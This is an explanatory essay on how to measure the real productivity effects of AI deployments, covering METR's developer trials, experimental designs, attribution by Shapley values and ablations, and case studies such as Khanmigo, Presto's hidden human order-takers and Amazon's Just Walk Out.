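Randomisation removes the problem of keen adopters because the assignment doesn't depend on how keen anyone is. In early 2025 METR, the nonprofit behind the study of merged code changes, used it to test whether AI saved time for experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it.

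Defining the tasks before random assignment matters because longer code or smaller tasks can inflate a count of output, but they can't change a task that is already defined.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Forecasts by specialists in economics and machine learning were further off, at cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

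The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct experience of the difference the AI made. Some also found work with AI less tiring, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

The experiment was small, and by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent before the researchers used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Plausible results range from tasks taking 55 per cent less time with AI to 193 per cent more, with a 66 to 79 per cent probability of a slowdown.

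The 19 per cent figure is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models, and worked on mature code they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not rule out AI being useful elsewhere, or later models speeding up the same developers. The study still shows how wrong people can be about their own time savings.

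### The February 2026 update

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026). The experiment covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. As before, developers described each task before METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for it.

| | Returning developers | New developers |
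|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time when they could use AI | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up, and that the estimates understate the speedup because of which developers and tasks were missing from the experiment.

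Some developers declined to join METR's study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a few such tasks can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5 per cent on seven of them and by 80 per cent on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the experiment will show a saving of 5 per cent, even with perfect randomisation. Across all ten tasks, the time falls from 100 hours to 72.5, a saving of 27.5 per cent.

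METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

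However, developers held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, and in the first experiment such expectations had proved badly wrong. TFD (2026) reanalysed the new data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a time saving of about 6 per cent overall. The saving was 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the rest. So the predictions were somewhat informative, although TFD picked the one-hour threshold after trying several approaches and gives no margin of error. TFD also estimated a saving of about 20 per cent by assuming that half the work was missing and that it resembled the best of what remained. These assumptions favour a large effect, and a reanalysis cannot recover the tasks that developers held back.

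METR therefore seems right that the figures are too low, but by how much is unknown. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase since early 2025. Its later *Progress Report* (METR, 2026) is firmer about the direction, stating that more recent models cause "material acceleration".

Selection may have affected the first experiment too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The slowdown across all of that developer's work may have been smaller than measured.

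In 2025, managers who trusted their developers' impressions would have reported a 20 per cent gain when the measured result was a loss. By early 2026, managers who took the 4 per cent figure at face value might have cancelled a tool that some developers refused to work without.

### What METR has found since

As of early December 2026, METR's research list included no newer trial comparing developers with and without AI. METR has tried other methods instead.

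*Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, 2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the *value* of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

The gap between speed and value makes sense because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the same work takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33 per cent. But the engineer uses the two spare hours to write four more pull requests, and this new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50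 per cent. The gain in value lies somewhere between the two, depending on how useful the extra pull requests are. Where AI makes a task dozens of times faster, the gap can be very large, since people start doing things that were never worth doing by hand.

Even the value figures are uncertain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how much the developers in the first experiment had overestimated their own gains. METR leans weakly toward thinking this knowledge made its staff more accurate, but it may have made them too pessimistic.

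In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of whether AI was speeding up a whole company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

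This is a before-and-after comparison, since there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. METR directly addressed one rival explanation, faster growth in computing power, and is confident that it does not account for the change. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80 per cent.

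### The effect of access and the effect of use

People who are given a tool don't always use it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in companies, found that workers with access to the same system differed widely in how intensively they used it. An experiment can therefore measure two effects. The *effect of access* is the difference in outcome between everyone who could use the AI, including those who didn't, and everyone who could not. The *effect of use* is the difference the AI makes when somebody uses it.

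Comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem of keen adopters, even inside a randomised trial. The usual solution is to divide the effect of access by the difference in usage that access produced:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{outcome with access} - \text{outcome without access}}{\text{share using it with access} - \text{share using it without}}$$

In METR's first experiment, screen recordings showed that developers used AI on 83.6 per cent of the tasks where it was allowed. Allowing AI made tasks take 19 per cent longer. If permission made no difference on tasks where developers didn't use AI, and nobody used it where it was forbidden, then using AI made tasks take about 23 per cent longer (19 divided by 0.836). The gap between the effect of allowing AI and the effect of using it was much larger for Alibaba's support staff assistant, because employees used its suggestions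 in only a fifth of their chats.

The division is valid only if access affects the outcome through use alone. If every licence comes with a training day that also teaches staff to write better notes, the estimate of the AI's effect will include the improvement from the training. The result also applies only to people who use the tool when they get access. Those who ignored it may have had good reason to, and forcing them to use it might help less or do harm.

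A finance director deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs to know the effect of giving people access to the tool, because the company pays even for licences that nobody uses. Someone deciding whether to spend money on training needs to know the effect of using the tool. A small effect of access can mean that the tool is poor, or that it is good but people aren't using it.

### Choosing what to randomise

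METR randomised tasks, but a company can also randomise people or whole sites, introduce the tool at different times, or encourage some staff to use it.

| Design | What it estimates | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise tasks | Effect of allowing AI on the tasks that people submit | People withhold tasks or abandon those without AI |
| Randomise people | Effect of giving a person access | Colleagues share the tool, and keen people refuse to take part |
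| Randomise sites | Effect of access on a whole team, including effects between colleagues | Too few sites for a precise answer |
| Staggered rollout | Effect of getting the tool earlier | Early sites make bad controls, and eventually no site is left without it |
| Encouragement | Effect of use on those whom the encouragement persuades | Few respond, or the encouragement changes something else |

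Randomising people works on a large scale. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 per cent. Nobody fixed the tasks in advance, so some of the increase could come from smaller tasks. METR considered randomising people in its own work. People assigned to one condition for all their tasks have less reason to withhold any, but the prospect of working entirely without AI would drive away even more developers, and the results would be less precise.

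Randomising sites costs more precision still, because people at the same site resemble each other. With m people at each site and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, n people are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A trial with 20 offices of 50 staff has 1,000 people, but if ρ is just 0.05 it is about as precise as a trial of 290 people randomised individually.

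Managers often accept a *staggered rollout* more readily than other designs because everyone receives the tool in the end. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used one to study an AI assistant for technical support staff. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) gives the average productivity gain in that study as 14 to 15 per cent, and 34 per cent for novices. The order of the rollout should be random; otherwise the most eager sites go first.

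Staggered rollouts can also mislead because a standard regression may use sites that already have the tool as controls for sites that get it later. Suppose an early site gets the tool in February and a late one in March, and staff at both get better at using it over time. The early site handles 1 more case an hour than normal in February and 3 more in March. The late site handles its normal number in February and 1 more an hour in March. Between February and March, the late site improved by 1 and the early site by 2. With the early site as the control, the tool appears to have reduced the late site's output by 1 case an hour, although it helped both sites. Analysts can avoid this by comparing each site only with sites that don't yet have the tool.

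In an *encouragement* design, everyone may use the AI, but a random half are encouraged to, for example by an invitation to a workshop. Suppose 60 per cent of invited staff use the tool and 20 per cent of the others do, and invited staff average 21 cases a day while the others average 20. The invitation raised output by 1 case and use by 40 percentage points, so using the tool adds 2.5 cases a day (1 ÷ 0.4) for staff who used it because they were invited. If the invitation had raised use by only 5 points, a chance difference of 0.2 cases between the groups would have looked like an effect of 4 cases a day.

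*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) combines the last two designs without an experiment. It treats firms' scheduled contract reviews as a push toward adopting GitHub Copilot, and divides the change in employment after a review by the change in adoption. Because the reviews come at different times, it also uses a method that avoids the problem with early sites. Its weakness is that a firm might make other decisions at a review that affect jobs, and the formula would count their effects as Copilot's.

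### When the control group changes too

All these designs assume that the AI doesn't affect people who don't have it. Effects on these people are called *spillovers*, and they can make an estimate too high or too low.

In the example of the two support teams, suppose the AI assistant handles simple cases so well that managers start sending the hard ones to the team without it. That team would have reached 530 seconds, but the hard cases keep it at 546. The real effect on the AI team is then 20 seconds instead of 36, and the other team is 16 seconds slower than it would have been. Suppose instead that the AI team shares its best answers with the other team, which would otherwise have reached only 560 seconds. The real effect is then 50 seconds, but the comparison shows only 36 because the tool helped both teams. At Microsoft, engineers who never used the coding agents may have had more code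 to review from those who did. That would have reduced the non-users' output and made the adopters' gain look larger.

Randomising whole sites contains most spillovers, because colleagues who affect one another are usually in the same group. It doesn't help when sites share a queue of customers.

This question is harder to answer once everyone relies on the tool. *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before it existed, and imagines a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and takes 20 by hand today. If the task takes 4 hours with AI, then AI saves 50 per cent of the time compared with 2024, but 80 per cent compared with a control group today. The first figure measures how much the company has gained since it adopted AI, and the second measures how much it would lose by switching AI off tomorrow. Quoting 80 per cent as the return on the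 original investment would therefore count a loss of skill as a benefit.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) mentions studies that use Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment. A ban avoids the bias that comes from studying volunteers, but it measures what people lose when they suddenly have to stop using the AI, including the time they need to readjust.

A company can set up a control group before the rollout, while people still know how to work without the tool. If it waits, the comparison may be worse and more expensive. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, and expects trials without AI to become more expensive as doing the work by hand takes longer.

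METR's newest experiment had no comparison group working without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot published on 30 November, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

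METR chose the task, so participants couldn't withhold one, and they didn't have to give up AI to take part. But the pilot used a single task with a clear numerical score, the kind on which AI tends to do best. It also measured only the gain from a better model. A company could use the design to decide whether an upgrade is worth the money, but it would need another comparison to find out what it gains from having AI at all.

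## Which part of the system produced the result?

A control group can show that a deployment improved the outcome, but not which part of the deployment was responsible. When a bank launches a support bot, the improvement may come from other changes made at the same time, such as a simpler refund form, corrected customer records, searchable policies, fixed rules for common requests or extra staff for the cases the bot can't handle. In some products, people the customer never sees do work that the customer credits to the AI.

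The bank needs to know which part produced the result because it will use the answer to decide how to spend money. If the new form produced most of the gain, other departments can copy the form without buying the model.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a company redesigns its process for handling cases and also adds an AI component. It tries the old and new processes, each with and without the AI, on randomly chosen cases.

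| Cases solved | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old process | 60% | 62% |
| New process | 70% | 74% |

The two changes together add 14 points. If we start from the old process and add the AI first, we credit the AI with 2 points and the new process with 12. If we add the new process first, we credit it with 10 points and the AI with 4.

Separately, the changes add 2 and 10 points, which accounts for 12 of the 14 points gained. The other 2 points are an *interaction*, a gain that appears only when both changes are in place (74 − 70 − 62 + 60 = 2). For example, the new process might ask customers for an order number, which the AI then uses to look up the order. If either change is missing, those cases go unsolved. Because all 2 points depend on both changes, no measurement can divide them between the two.

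The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, divides them by convention. It averages what a part adds over every order in which the parts could have arrived:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

In this formula, n is the number of parts, S is any set of parts that doesn't include part i, and v(S) is the result with only the parts in S. With two parts, both weights are one half, so the AI gets (2 + 4)/2 = 3 points and the new process gets 11. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists the four conditions that only this rule satisfies: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes the result gets nothing, and shares add when games are combined. These conditions are sensible for sharing a bonus between two teams, but they are not facts about the cases.

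If the company already has the new process and is deciding whether to renew the AI licence, the AI adds 4 points. If it still has the old process and is considering buying the AI alone, the AI adds 2. No decision open to the company would gain it 3 points. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases a month and the licence costs $8,000 a month. With the new process in place, the AI solves 400 more cases, at $20 each. A vendor who divides the same bill by all 1,400 additional cases, from the process and the AI together, will quote $5.71 per case.

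The licence question also takes far fewer cases to answer. A measured gain of 4 points from the AI under the new process would be distinguishable from zero with about 970 cases in each of two groups. A measured interaction of 2 points would need about 8,400 cases in each of four groups.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an agent built on a small model. On 100 school mathematics problems, the agent with all five parts solved 24 per cent, while one with only tool use, reasoning and reflection solved 43 per cent. Planning had a Shapley value of −5.7 points, which means that adding it lowered the score on average. The 43 per cent was the best of 32 results on the same 100 problems, so luck probably explains part of the 19-point gap, but the gap is too wide for luck to explain all of it.

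### Replacing the model

Most companies can't test every combination, so they use an *ablation*, which removes or replaces one part to see how much the result depends on it. In a wrapper or an agent pipeline, the most informative ablation usually replaces only the model with something cheaper. Suppose a wrapper answers employees' questions about company policy, and a team runs four versions on the same 1,000 past questions (again with invented numbers).

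| What produces the answer | Answered correctly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model with search | 82% | $400 |
| Cheaper model with search | 80% | $60 |
| Search alone, showing the best-matching page | 71% | $5 |
| Fixed replies to the 50 commonest questions | 55% | $1 |

The leading model adds 11 points to the score from search alone, and the cheaper model adds 9. The leading model's 20 extra correct answers cost $340, or $17 each, which is worth paying only if a wrong answer costs the company more than $17. Search may work well only because someone tidied up the policies first. The team could test this by running search on the old documents.

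An ablation can make a useful part look useless if another part does the same job. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) built an agent in layers to play a version of Battleship. When it only tracked where the ships probably were, it won 50 per cent of 54 games. Adding fixed planning code, with no language model, raised this to 74 per cent. A mid-size reasoning model playing without any of this code won 78 per cent. The code and the model are therefore rough substitutes, and a team that had both might lose little by removing either.

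Their most elaborate agent did worse. Extra rules for revising the plan lowered the win rate to about 56 per cent, and letting a small language model make some of the revisions left it at 54 per cent. The model acted on only 4 per cent of turns. Nearly all of the agent's skill came from ordinary code, though someone who saw the finished agent might have called it an AI player.

The effects measured by ablations can also add up to more than the total gain. In the two-by-two example, removing the AI lowers the result by 4 points and removing the new process lowers it by 12. These add up to 16, although the full gain was 14, because each removal also eliminates the benefit of combining the two. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a real case. Removing a file of lessons from an agent reduced performance on new tasks by 0.076. Removing a ledger, along with the controls that depended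 on it, reduced it by 0.145, though the ledger alone had no measurable benefit. The two reductions add up to 0.221, but all the software around the model had added only 0.092.

Sometimes nobody has run ablations to show what each part of the system contributes. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a pipeline of eight agents and acknowledges that no result can be traced to a single agent, because each works on the previous one's output. It therefore makes claims only about the pipeline as a whole, which is the right policy for a company that hasn't run ablations either.

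### Simple baselines at equal cost

A complicated agent usually makes more model calls than a simple one, and extra calls alone can raise accuracy. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five attempts is right 84 per cent of the time. A pipeline of five specialised agents that also scores 84 per cent has gained no accuracy from specialisation. A fair comparison allows the simple system the same number of model calls.

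*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared three elaborate coding agents with simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their code, reflected on errors or explored alternative solutions. The baselines called a model again whenever its code failed the example tests. One baseline, "warming", made up to five attempts with gradually more randomness, and no agent was significantly more accurate than it. Two of the agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50 per cent more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more.

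The papers that introduced such agents had not compared them with these baselines, so readers had credited planning and reflection with gains that retries could explain. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether the techniques would help on harder problems. Retrying also requires a test that shows when an answer is wrong. HumanEval supplies one with each problem, but a support bot has no comparable check on its first answer.

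*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini families. It gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs, including debates and ensembles, the same budget of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. The single agent did as well or better, except when the model made poor use of the material in its context.

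*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) sets out a method that a company can borrow for comparing a pipeline with a single agent, using a tax task. The researchers choose one version of the pipeline before seeing any results and measure how many tokens it uses per case. They then re-tune the single agent so that its token use is within 10 per cent of the pipeline's, and run both systems five times on the same 40 cases. The agent is re-tuned because a simple system that nobody has tuned is too easy to beat.

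However, current models can still depend heavily on their *scaffold*, the software that organises an agent's work. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on 39 tasks that involve reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code. Two of their scaffolds and two of their models make another two-by-two table:

| Tasks solved | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
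|---|---|---|
| OpenCode scaffold | 82% | 85% |
| CORE-Agent scaffold | 100% | 51% |

Switching from OpenCode to CORE-Agent raises one model's score by 18 points and lowers the other's by 33. (GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning effort in OpenCode, but effort made little difference to its score in a third scaffold.) The best result came from a particular pairing, so it makes little sense to credit the model or the scaffold alone. For the same reason, a company can't judge a model by swapping it into a scaffold that suits another one.

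Starace (2026) predicted in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but found that they did not. Opus 4.7's accuracy on harder questions varied by 28 points across three scaffolds, excluding runs that hit a software defect. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One of the scaffolds also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

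Elaborate scaffolds don't always help, though. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that with Opus 4.5, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines scored 76.8 per cent on coding tasks, while a much more elaborate one scored 77.6. The short scaffold had scored 52.8 per cent with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so nearly all of the improvement from 52.8 to 77.6 came from the model.

Current systems that perform alike still differ in cost. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort passed 55.1 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort passed 55.3 per cent, but Astra used an average of 6 reasoning tokens a run and Gemini used 41,299. Higher spending often improves results. More effort raised Opus 5.5's pass rate on the same benchmark by 26 points, and *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests software design, found a strong correlation between cost and score. An equal-cost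 comparison therefore helps show what the extra money bought, and it won't always favour the cheaper option.

### The AI tutor in Tennessee

The best field evidence on this question comes from schools. Khan Academy provides online lessons and practice exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, offers hints and questions but not answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied the two together in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use both in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial work.

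The programme raised test scores by about 0.06 standard deviations in the first school year and by 0.08 in the second. These gains are small, but they are relative to a control group, so they are real and the deployment was not an illusory solution. The comparison does not show whether the tutor contributed to them.

Pupils in the programme did about 30 minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, matched to their latest test results. All but four of the 18 schools also used mathematics software in their control sessions. The two groups therefore differed in several ways at once, and the trial had no group using Khan Academy without the tutor, Khanmigo, which would have isolated the tutor's effect. *AI-Powered Tutoring*, the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, explains that everyone in the programme got the tutor to give the study the most statistical power to measure the effect of the full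 programme.

That was a reasonable choice. The estimated effect per term was only about twice its standard error. The trial would have had to be roughly 16 times as large to detect, with the same confidence, a contribution from the tutor a quarter the size of that effect.

Indirect evidence suggests that most of the gain came from the practice. An hour on the platform raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the tutor had estimated 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. The trial's estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from zero to 0.015, so this comparison can't rule out some benefit from the tutor. Within the programme, pupils who mastered more skills improved more. After the researchers accounted for skills mastered, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. The researchers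 did not randomise how much pupils chatted, so this evidence is also only suggestive.

The usage records are more persuasive. In the second year, 96 per cent of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were short answers to Khanmigo's questions, which may be how pupils respond to a tutor that asks many questions. In January 2026 Khan Academy set the chat window to open by default, and pupils' use of Khanmigo did not detectably change.

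In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, focuses on a larger figure, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. Oreopoulos and Low calculated this by dividing the second-year effect of 0.084 by the share of time pupils spent in remedial sessions, 61 per cent. It is a legitimate estimate of the effect of taking part, although it is too high if pupils keep benefiting after they leave. But it combines the effects of the practice and the tutor, so it would be wrong to quote it as the effect of an AI tutor.

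A tutor may be good even if pupils ignore it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that it was ready for keen students, but that "most students don't use it that way". At about $15 per pupil a year, the programme may well be worth buying whichever part works. The risk is that another district will credit the tutor, give its pupils Khanmigo to use at home and drop the supervised practice.

### Presto's drive-through orders

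Sometimes undisclosed human workers produce part of the result. Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, which took orders at drive-through windows. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against the company for misleading investors, and Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto told investors in five filings that the product eliminated "human order taking". In the version that Presto had built itself, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India typed in every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed workers for about 70 per cent of orders.

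The ablation is easy to do on paper. Without the workers, the original version would have completed no orders at all.

Presto also reported that over 95 per cent of orders went through without intervention, but it counted only intervention by *restaurant* staff. In January 2023 one executive objected that the company was not disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". That December, Presto disclosed that the average rate was 85 per cent even by this measure.

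Presto's measure is fairly good for a restaurant that is short of staff, because the restaurant's problem shrinks if its employees no longer take orders, even if someone else types them in. But the measure is badly misleading for an investor, because a company that needs a worker for every order has to hire more workers as it grows.

Presto left out its technology supplier as well as the workers. From November 2021 to September 2022, every unit it deployed ran on speech technology from another company, Hi Auto, which Presto described as "our technology". Hi Auto also supplied the completion rates of 95 to 99 per cent that Presto reported in that period, and Presto had not checked them. There is nothing wrong with selling a product built on another company's technology, but an investor would want to know that the supplier could leave.

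The SEC ordered Presto to stop but imposed no civil penalty, as The D&O Diary notes. It applied a provision on misleading investors that requires only negligence. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that investors bought Presto's assets in December 2024 and continued to develop the product.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out

The dispute over Amazon's Just Walk Out is less clear-cut. The system uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers take, so they can leave without checking out. In May 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on it as of mid-2022. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites the report's figure of about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, compared with a target of 20 to 50.

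The story drew little attention until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the system from its US grocery stores. It then spread widely, and many people took it to mean that workers in India were watching shoppers and ringing up their purchases. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* said the outlet's reporting had been distorted. The jobs in the original story included labelling images and videos to train the system and double-checking some transactions.

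Amazon (2024) called the reports "erroneous". It said that staff label shopping data to improve the models, and that the software produces receipts automatically, without staff watching live video. A spokesperson added that staff may check "a small minority of shopping visits" when the software's confidence is low, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*.

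The two figures could both be right, even though 70 per cent is not a small minority. The system may have improved between 2022 and 2024, or the 700 reviews may have included labelling for training. Amazon disputed the reported number of staff but did not give a review rate in its post, so outsiders can't tell. Unlike Presto's first version, Amazon's system would, by the company's account, still produce a receipt for every shopper without the reviewers, though presumably with more mistakes.

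The removal of Just Walk Out from grocery stores doesn't settle the question either. Amazon says that people on a big weekly shop preferred its Dash Cart, a trolley that shows a running total. The Information's original story, *How Amazon’s Big Bet on ‘Just Walk Out’ Stumbled*, reported that the team had struggled to control costs. Both may be true. The system was still spreading in smaller shops and was in more than 140 locations owned by other companies. Shoppers benefit from avoiding a queue even if somebody in India later checks the receipt. One stadium store reported 85 per cent more transactions per game after installing the system, although a new store could also have drawn more customers for other reasons.

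### When human support makes a claim false

Human support is legitimate when it trains a model, handles cases the software can't, or checks quality, as long as the seller's claims remain true when those people are counted. The claim "You can leave without queuing" is true however many people review receipts, but "Eliminates human order taking" is false if even a modest share of orders needs a person. A claim of "95 per cent automated" means little unless the seller specifies whose work it counts. Hidden labour has the opposite effect to nominal human review, which makes a system look more closely supervised than it is.

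Claims about savings need the most care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restaurant takes 1,000 orders a day and its staff spend a minute on each, or 16.7 hours. A voice product then replaces them, but remote workers behind it spend 45 seconds on each order, or 12.5 hours. The restaurant's staff save 16.7 hours, but total labour falls by only 4.2 hours, a quarter. If the remote workers earn a third as much per hour, the wage bill falls by 75 per cent. Paying for the original 16.7 hours at the lower wage would have cut it by 67 per cent, so most of the saving comes from cheaper labour, which the restaurant could have used without the product by having remote workers take orders by telephone.

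Heavy human support early on can also be a sensible investment, because people's corrections show engineers where the software fails, but the amount of support should then decline. The share of Presto's orders that needed human help fell from 100 per cent to about 70 per cent in the newer version, which is some progress, though far from what Presto had told investors. A buyer can ask the vendor for the minutes of human work per 1,000 cases, including contractors' work, in each of the past several quarters. If that number is flat while the vendor describes the product as learning, the buyer is mostly paying for human labour.

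## How common are illusory solutions, and when is the diagnosis wrong?

Presto's voice product and the first sepsis alerts became well known because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often AI deployments fail. Several widely quoted figures appear to give the overall rate, the most famous being that 95 per cent of companies' AI projects show no return.

### The 95 per cent claim

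The 95 per cent figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works on AI agents. Estrada (2025) made it famous in a Fortune article that August. MIT NANDA describes the figure as the share of organisations "getting zero return", as the share of pilots with no measurable effect on profit and loss, and as a failure rate for AI products. Estrada added another version, in which only about 5 per cent of pilots achieve "rapid revenue acceleration".

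All of these go back to one set of figures, which covers only specialised AI tools that a company built or bought for a particular job:

| Stage | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Evaluated such a tool | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% |
| Put it into production | 5% |

As the podcast host Wiblin (2026) points out, most of the 95 per cent therefore never ran a pilot. A quarter of the organisations that did run one succeeded. MIT NANDA also left general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT out of these figures because they "primarily enhance individual productivity, not P&L performance". Nearly 40 per cent of organisations had deployed such tools.

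The sample was small. According to PPC Land, the researchers looked at over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. Wiblin thinks the 5 per cent comes only from the interviews, which would mean two or three companies. If it was three, then even with a random sample the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 per cent, and the success rate among the ten or so that ran pilots could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

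A tool counted as a success if users or executives had "remarked" that it caused a marked and sustained improvement in productivity or profit. Wiblin, who puts the time limit at six months, calls this an extremely high bar because a project that breaks even or needs another year counts as a failure. But nobody had to measure the improvement, so an executive's mistaken impression could have put an illusory solution among the successes. Wiblin also goes beyond the data in saying that a quarter of custom applications rapidly turn a profit.

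Wiblin also objects that all four authors work on AI agent systems, which their report recommends as the remedy. The report lists NANDA itself among the promising systems. MIT NANDA does call its figures only "directionally accurate" and warns that organisations may have defined success differently.

By mid-2025, few organisations in a small sample regularly used a specialised AI tool that someone there credited with a large effect. This is weak evidence about how common illusory solutions are, because a company that never started a project, or dropped one, usually has no improving numbers to be misled by.

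The same goes for another popular statistic, S&P Global's (2025) finding that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production had risen from 17 to 42 per cent. An abandoned project is a visible failure, and sometimes a sign that the company tested it properly. A company that has never stopped a pilot may be more likely to have an illusory solution.

### What executives report

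Central banks and academic economists have surveyed far more firms and chosen them more carefully. For *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), four research teams put the same questions to almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, using panels that resemble each country's businesses. They found that 69 per cent of firms used some form of AI, but 89 per cent reported no effect on their productivity over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29 per cent.

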